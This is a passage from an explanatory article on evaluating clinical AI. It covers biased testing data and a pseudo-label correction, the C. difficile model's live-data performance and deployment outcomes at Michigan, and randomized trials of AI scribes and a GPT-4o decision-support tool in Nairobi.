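| Blood culture | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
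| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test and less likely to get the other three. In the press release *Accounting for bias in medical data*, Smith (2024) gives the gap as "up to 4.5%", more than twice the largest difference in favor of white patients in this matched comparison. In Boston, about 9 more white than Black patients per 1,000 had a blood culture. This difference is small in absolute terms, but fewer than 11 patients in 100 had a culture at all, so Black patients were 8 or 9% less likely to have one.

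The study can't show which group received the right amount of testing. White patients may have had unnecessary tests, or the groups may have differed in ways the matching didn't account for, such as other illnesses. Gotkine (2024), in *Black patients less likely to receive diagnostic testing in emergency department*, reports a similar finding from independent research led by Michael Ellenbogen at Johns Hopkins, in which Black emergency patients with vague diagnoses were less likely than white patients to get related diagnostic tests.

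Wiens said in Smith's release that if some groups are systematically undertested, "you are baking this bias into your model". She also told WEMU, a local radio station, that models trained on biased data can replicate the bias. The researchers measured only how often doctors ordered tests, but WEMU's headline, *U-M study finds medical AI may misdiagnose patients of color* (2024), gives the impression that they had tested an AI system.

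To see how the bias would enter a model, suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a serious infection. Doctors test 80 of the infected patients in group A and 60 in group B, and the tests make no errors. Developers commonly label untested patients as healthy, so the training data show infection rates of 8% and 6% when the true rate is 10% in both. A model that reproduces these rates underestimates risk in both groups, but more so in group B. If doctors then use it to decide whom to test, they will test group B even less. The model would still look accurate if checked against the same records, as in Wiens's example of women with undiagnosed heart failure.

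### Correcting for patients nobody tested

One remedy is to train only on patients who had the test, but this discards much of the data, and the model may fail on people unlike those whom doctors usually test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a method that keeps everyone. It works as follows:

1. Train a first model on tested patients, whose results are known.
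2. Train a separate model to estimate how likely each patient was to be tested, given their clinical data and race.
3. Replace the "healthy" label of each untested patient with the first model's estimate of their risk. Tested patients keep their real results.
4. Retrain the risk model on these labels, lowering the estimates for untested patients, and lowering them most for those who were most likely to be tested.
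5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The adjustment in step 4 offsets the original bias. Labeling untested patients as healthy makes a model rank people from a heavily tested group too high, because more of their illnesses are on record. Lowering estimates where testing is common restores some of the balance. In the method's formula, an untested patient with an estimated risk of 30% would drop to about 24% in one round if similar patients had a 90% chance of being tested, but only to 28% if they had a 30% chance. (This treats the patient in isolation. In practice, the known results of similar patients also influence the estimate.)

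The method assumes that, among patients with the same relevant clinical data, race can affect whether doctors test a patient but not whether the patient is ill. If a disease is more common in one group for reasons missing from the chart, the correction could be wrong. The method also can't learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

To test the correction, Chang and Wiens needed to know who was really ill, so they took 5,301 Black and white hospital patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture, and treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true. They then simulated biased testing decisions and relabeled the patients left untested in the simulation as healthy. In their main scenario, the corrected model reached a median AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the original diagnoses. The best competing method reached 0.593. Smith reported that without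 the correction, the biased data made the model worse than guessing.

The correction thus recovered nearly all the accuracy available, but the gain was small because even the model trained on complete diagnoses predicted poorly. Results on fairness were mixed. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller accuracy gap between Black and white patients than the corrected model, although one of the three was useless as a predictor. The model trained on the original diagnoses had a larger gap than the corrected one, so complete testing alone would not guarantee equal accuracy.

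The researchers also designed the simulated bias themselves. Nobody knows the missing diagnoses for real untested patients, and past records can't supply them. Those records also can't show whether doctors would test more fairly if they used a corrected model. Chang and Wiens wrote that ethical use of their method requires a prospective evaluation, such as having the model shadow human decision-makers.

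## Testing AI on current patients and measuring whether it helps them

A prospective evaluation of the kind Chang and Wiens wanted would measure a model's accuracy on new patients, but not whether those patients fare better, because a prediction helps them only if a clinician does something useful with it. Wiens and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto, one of her co-authors on the 2019 roadmap, addressed this problem in *Is AI actually improving healthcare?*, a short article published in *Nature Medicine* on 21 April 2026. According to the emergency physician Isenegger's summary in *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (2026), their answer is that in many cases nobody knows.

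According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, Goldenberg and Wiens argued that most studies measure how algorithms perform on old or tightly controlled data, and that research funding may reward novelty and high scores over tests of clinical effect. Even when patients do better, the cause is often unclear. If sepsis deaths fall after a hospital starts using a tool, the tool may be the reason, but so may extra staff, better training, or people taking more care because they know they are being watched. Goldenberg and Wiens therefore asked for more randomized and other prospective studies that measure patient outcomes. They also wanted monitoring after deployment and stronger standards for reporting and regulation.

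Wiens made the same case that week in an interview with MIT Technology Review and said she did not want to stop hospitals from adopting AI. Her center, AI&DHI, described the interview as being about the importance of evaluation and "not just blindly adopting" in its notice, *Health-care AI is here. We don't know if it actually helps patients*.

### Testing the C. difficile model on live data

One example is her group's C. difficile model, which weighs 8,070 yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they have received a particular drug, and produces a new risk score each day. The group trained it on 175,934 hospital stays between 2013 and 2017. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021), with Wiens as last author, describes then running the model in silent mode at Michigan from July 2020 to June 2021.

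A model may perform worse in use because of dataset shift, a difference between the data it was built on and the data it receives in use. Researchers had mostly blamed changes in patients and medical practice over time, but Ötles and colleagues suspected that the way data reach the model also matters. Michigan's research database receives hospital records between a day and a week late, after several rounds of processing. A live tool needs data sooner, when some of it is still provisional. For example, doctors often cancel or change a drug order after entering it, and laboratories may mark a result as abnormal up to a day after filing it.

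To separate the two causes, the team extracted the same patients' records from the research database after the live year ended. This gave three sets of results. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, so lower is better.

| Source of the data | Period | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research database | July 2019 to June 2020 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
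| Research database | July 2020 to June 2021 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed | July 2020 to June 2021 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Between the two years of research data, the AUROC rose by 0.005, so the passage of time did not worsen the model's ranking of patients. Switching from research data to the live feed for the same patients lowered the AUROC by 0.016. The net drop was 0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so chance could explain all of it. The result also comes from one hospital in a pandemic year, when Michigan opened new COVID-19 units and other wards emptied. Other hospitals could use the method even if they got different numbers.

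The Brier score shows the opposite pattern. Nearly all of its deterioration came with the change of year, and only 0.003 came from the live feed. The Brier scores for both years were poor. Giving every patient the average risk would have scored about 0.007, so the model's output was useful for ranking patients but not as a probability. The share of alerts that were correct also fell, from 3.6% to 2.6%. Some of that drop may be chance, since there were fewer than 200 infections in each year. But a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed it, because the AUROC showed almost no change.

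To find the fault in the live feed, the team replaced one group of data at a time with the research version. Correcting medication history made the most difference, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the year. The researchers also found that the two systems processed patient location codes differently, which new code could fix. They switched from records of drugs ordered to records of drugs given, because records of drugs given change less. The live system had also failed to run on 10 days. Of the 46 patients whose two scores differed greatly, 41 had been in the hospital during long stretches of missing data.

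A hospital can use this kind of comparison to work out what to repair. If accuracy falls in both versions of the data, the patients or their care have probably changed, and the model may need retraining. If it falls only in the live version, retraining on research data would not fix the fault.

### Infections and antibiotic use at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine began using the model in patient care between September and December 2022. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) compared September 2021 through August 2022 with calendar year 2023. Each 12-month period had about 40,000 hospitalizations. Wiens was the paper's senior author.

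The team chose a threshold that it expected to catch 31% of infections while producing about five alerts a week per unit. In ten units, a high score triggered two messages to the patient's doctor or other main practitioner. One requested a door sign telling everyone to wash with soap and water, because alcohol-based sanitizer does not work well against the bacterium's spores. The other suggested ways to make the patient less susceptible, such as stopping unnecessary antibiotics, which can kill the gut microbes that keep C. difficile in check. Pharmacists throughout the hospital saw high-risk patients flagged, and physicians from the study team reviewed the records of those at highest risk.

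The main outcome was the infection rate. The antibiotic figures below are days of treatment per 1,000 days patients spent in the hospital.

| Outcome | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. difficile infections per 10,000 patient-days | 5.76 | 5.65 | −0.11 (−1.43 to 1.18) |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 59.21 | 49.58 | −9.64 (−12.93 to −6.28) |
| Ampicillin-sulbactam | 20.45 | 17.63 | −2.82 (−4.59 to −1.03) |
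| Clindamycin | 3.38 | 2.34 | −1.04 (−1.60 to −0.47) |

Infections barely changed. The interval runs from a drop of a quarter to a rise of a fifth, and the team had planned the study to detect a program that was at least 30% effective. The "before" figure is also adjusted. The unadjusted rate rose from about 5.0 to 5.7, but the later patients were sicker, and a third of them had been in the hospital in the previous 90 days, compared with a quarter of the earlier group. Tang and colleagues matched the two groups on recent hospital stays and other characteristics, so this result depends on how well the matching worked.

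Staff followed only part of the program, which is one likely reason for the disappointing result. According to EMJ's *AI Helps Reduce High-Risk Antibiotic Use in Hospitals*, pharmacists acted on the alerts, but staff followed the handwashing instructions poorly. The door sign was the only measure meant to keep the bacterium away from the patient. The model may therefore have identified the right patients without reducing their exposure much.

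The evidence on antibiotics is better. Use of piperacillin-tazobactam fell by 16.8% among patients the model had flagged and did not change significantly among the rest, as we would expect if the alerts were responsible. But a separate campaign to cut antibiotic use among the sickest patients could produce the same pattern. Michigan Engineering's announcement, *Clinically deployed AI guidance for preventing C. difficile spread* (2025), reports 10% to 15% fewer days on antimicrobials, with no increase in deaths, readmissions or length of stay. That range seems to describe particular drugs. Total use across the seven antibiotic categories that Tang and colleagues report fell by about 6.5%, because use of some alternatives went up.

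The study supports what Wiens told Moore in January 2026 about progress on antimicrobial stewardship, at least for three antibiotics. It does not show that the model prevents infections. HCPLive (2025) quotes the researchers acknowledging that they studied a single center without randomization and calling for randomized trials. By mid-2025 Wiens was handing the project over to Michigan Medicine, so the hospital will have to keep checking the model after its developers move on.

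### How often hospitals and developers check

Few tools receive this much scrutiny. In a survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, about 65% of US hospitals used predictive tools, and two-thirds of those hospitals had checked the tools' accuracy. About 22% of all hospitals were therefore using tools whose accuracy they had not checked. Fewer hospitals had checked for bias. Checking accuracy is also much less demanding than the Michigan study, which measured what happened to patients.

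Regulators rarely require evidence about patients either. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Some of the others may well help patients, and mortality would be an unsuitable test for software that measures a bone on a scan. But a hospital that buys an authorized device usually cannot look up whether it improves outcomes.

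The evidence is stronger for medical imaging. The cardiologist Topol (2026) writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that randomized trials have validated AI's ability to produce more accurate readings of medical images. More accurate readings should help patients, but only if they lead to better treatment. Researchers have occasionally shown that AI improves patients' outcomes. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Topol welcomed a large randomized trial in real-world care in which medical AI reduced mortality, and he wanted many more like it. Trials can therefore detect the kind of benefit Goldenberg and Wiens are asking about.

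### AI scribes help staff, but their effect on patients is unknown

Researchers have also run randomized trials of AI scribes, but have mostly measured effects on clinicians. Isenegger describes a trial that Lukac and colleagues published in December 2025, in which 238 physicians used one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, or worked as usual. Isenegger reports that only Nabla significantly cut documentation time, while scores suggested a lighter burden of work with both products. In a 2025 study by Olson and colleagues of 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study was not randomized, so some of the improvement may reflect early enthusiasm or a less busy month.

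A hospital could reasonably buy a scribe for these benefits alone, but they are not evidence that patients live longer, return to the hospital less often or get the right diagnosis more often. Doctors who are less exhausted might make fewer mistakes, though a scribe could also introduce errors that a hurried doctor fails to correct.

Wiens told MIT Technology Review that she also worried about how scribes might affect clinicians' thinking. Doctors who write their own notes have to decide which findings matter and how they fit together, and may notice a question they didn't ask. They can skip much of this work if they only edit a finished draft, which would explain her doubts about giving them one. Researchers wouldn't detect this problem by measuring documentation time or burnout. They would have to compare the diagnoses and treatment decisions of doctors with and without a scribe.

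### A trial in Nairobi that measured patient outcomes

A 2026 trial in Kenya, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured both the quality of care and its results at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients on their own, typed their notes into an electronic record. For 52 of the 103 officers, chosen at random, the language model GPT-4o checked the notes in the background. According to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a green signal meant the model had found no problem, yellow a minor one and red a critical one. The researchers randomized officers instead of patients so that officers would not have to switch between routines, a problem the roadmap had warned about.

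An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with AI and 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR called this a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that the AI group had eight more failures and that the decrease appears only after adjustment.

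The estimate corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one would matter for a tool that costs 4 cents per patient. The researchers linked no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Reviewers assessed 2,000 of the records, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with AI. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan rose by a similar amount. Since the tool prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, some of this improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever, which should depend less on how well officers write their notes, did not differ measurably.

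The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the tool's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered most of these decisions unjustified. The officers in Nairobi may have lost some of the tool's benefit by setting aside good advice, whereas clinicians in the experiments on automation bias trusted bad predictions too much.

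The primary care setting also limited what the trial could find. Alastair Denniston, one of its authors, pointed out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients get better with little treatment. Better clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. His co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

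### Trials are slow, costly and soon out of date

That figure supports a common objection to the testing Wiens wants. If a trial of nearly 10,000 patients cannot show whether a cheap tool works, hospitals might wait years for an answer. The C. difficile project took about a decade to get from its early models to a measured effect on care, according to Michigan Engineering.

But a trial can be quick when the software already runs inside the medical record. The Nairobi team enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks. Rare outcomes are a harder problem, but researchers can reduce it by testing tools where bad outcomes are common, such as among patients with sepsis. A hospital that must introduce software one unit at a time anyway could use the roadmap's stepped-wedge design and randomize the order at little extra cost.

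Software can also change faster than journals publish. The Nairobi trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expected newer versions to do better and described their results as "a temporal benchmark". A trial of an old version still provides some guidance, because reasons for failure such as ignored alerts may persist when the model improves. Monitoring after deployment can show whether a new version is as accurate as the old one and whether staff use it the same way, but not whether patients still benefit, so a major change would justify another randomized comparison. In the 2025 JAMA Summit report, Wiens and her co-signers accepted that current methods are too slow. They called for better evaluation methods and the data infrastructure to produce reliable knowledge about these tools quickly.

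Cost is the most serious objection to this testing for small hospitals. Michigan had its own engineers, a custom data feed and physicians who could spend working days reviewing records. A rural hospital that buys its software from a vendor has none of these. The Summit report's proposals for shared infrastructure and better incentives would help. So would the stronger reporting and regulatory standards that Goldenberg and Wiens want, because developers would have to do more of the testing before selling their software. Larger hospital systems could also run the trials and publish the results for everyone.

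Hospitals still have to do some of this work themselves. The faults that Ötles and colleagues found were in Michigan's data feed, so no trial elsewhere would have revealed them. A small hospital could still run a new tool silently for a few months, confirm each day that it had produced scores, and count how many of its alerts were correct.
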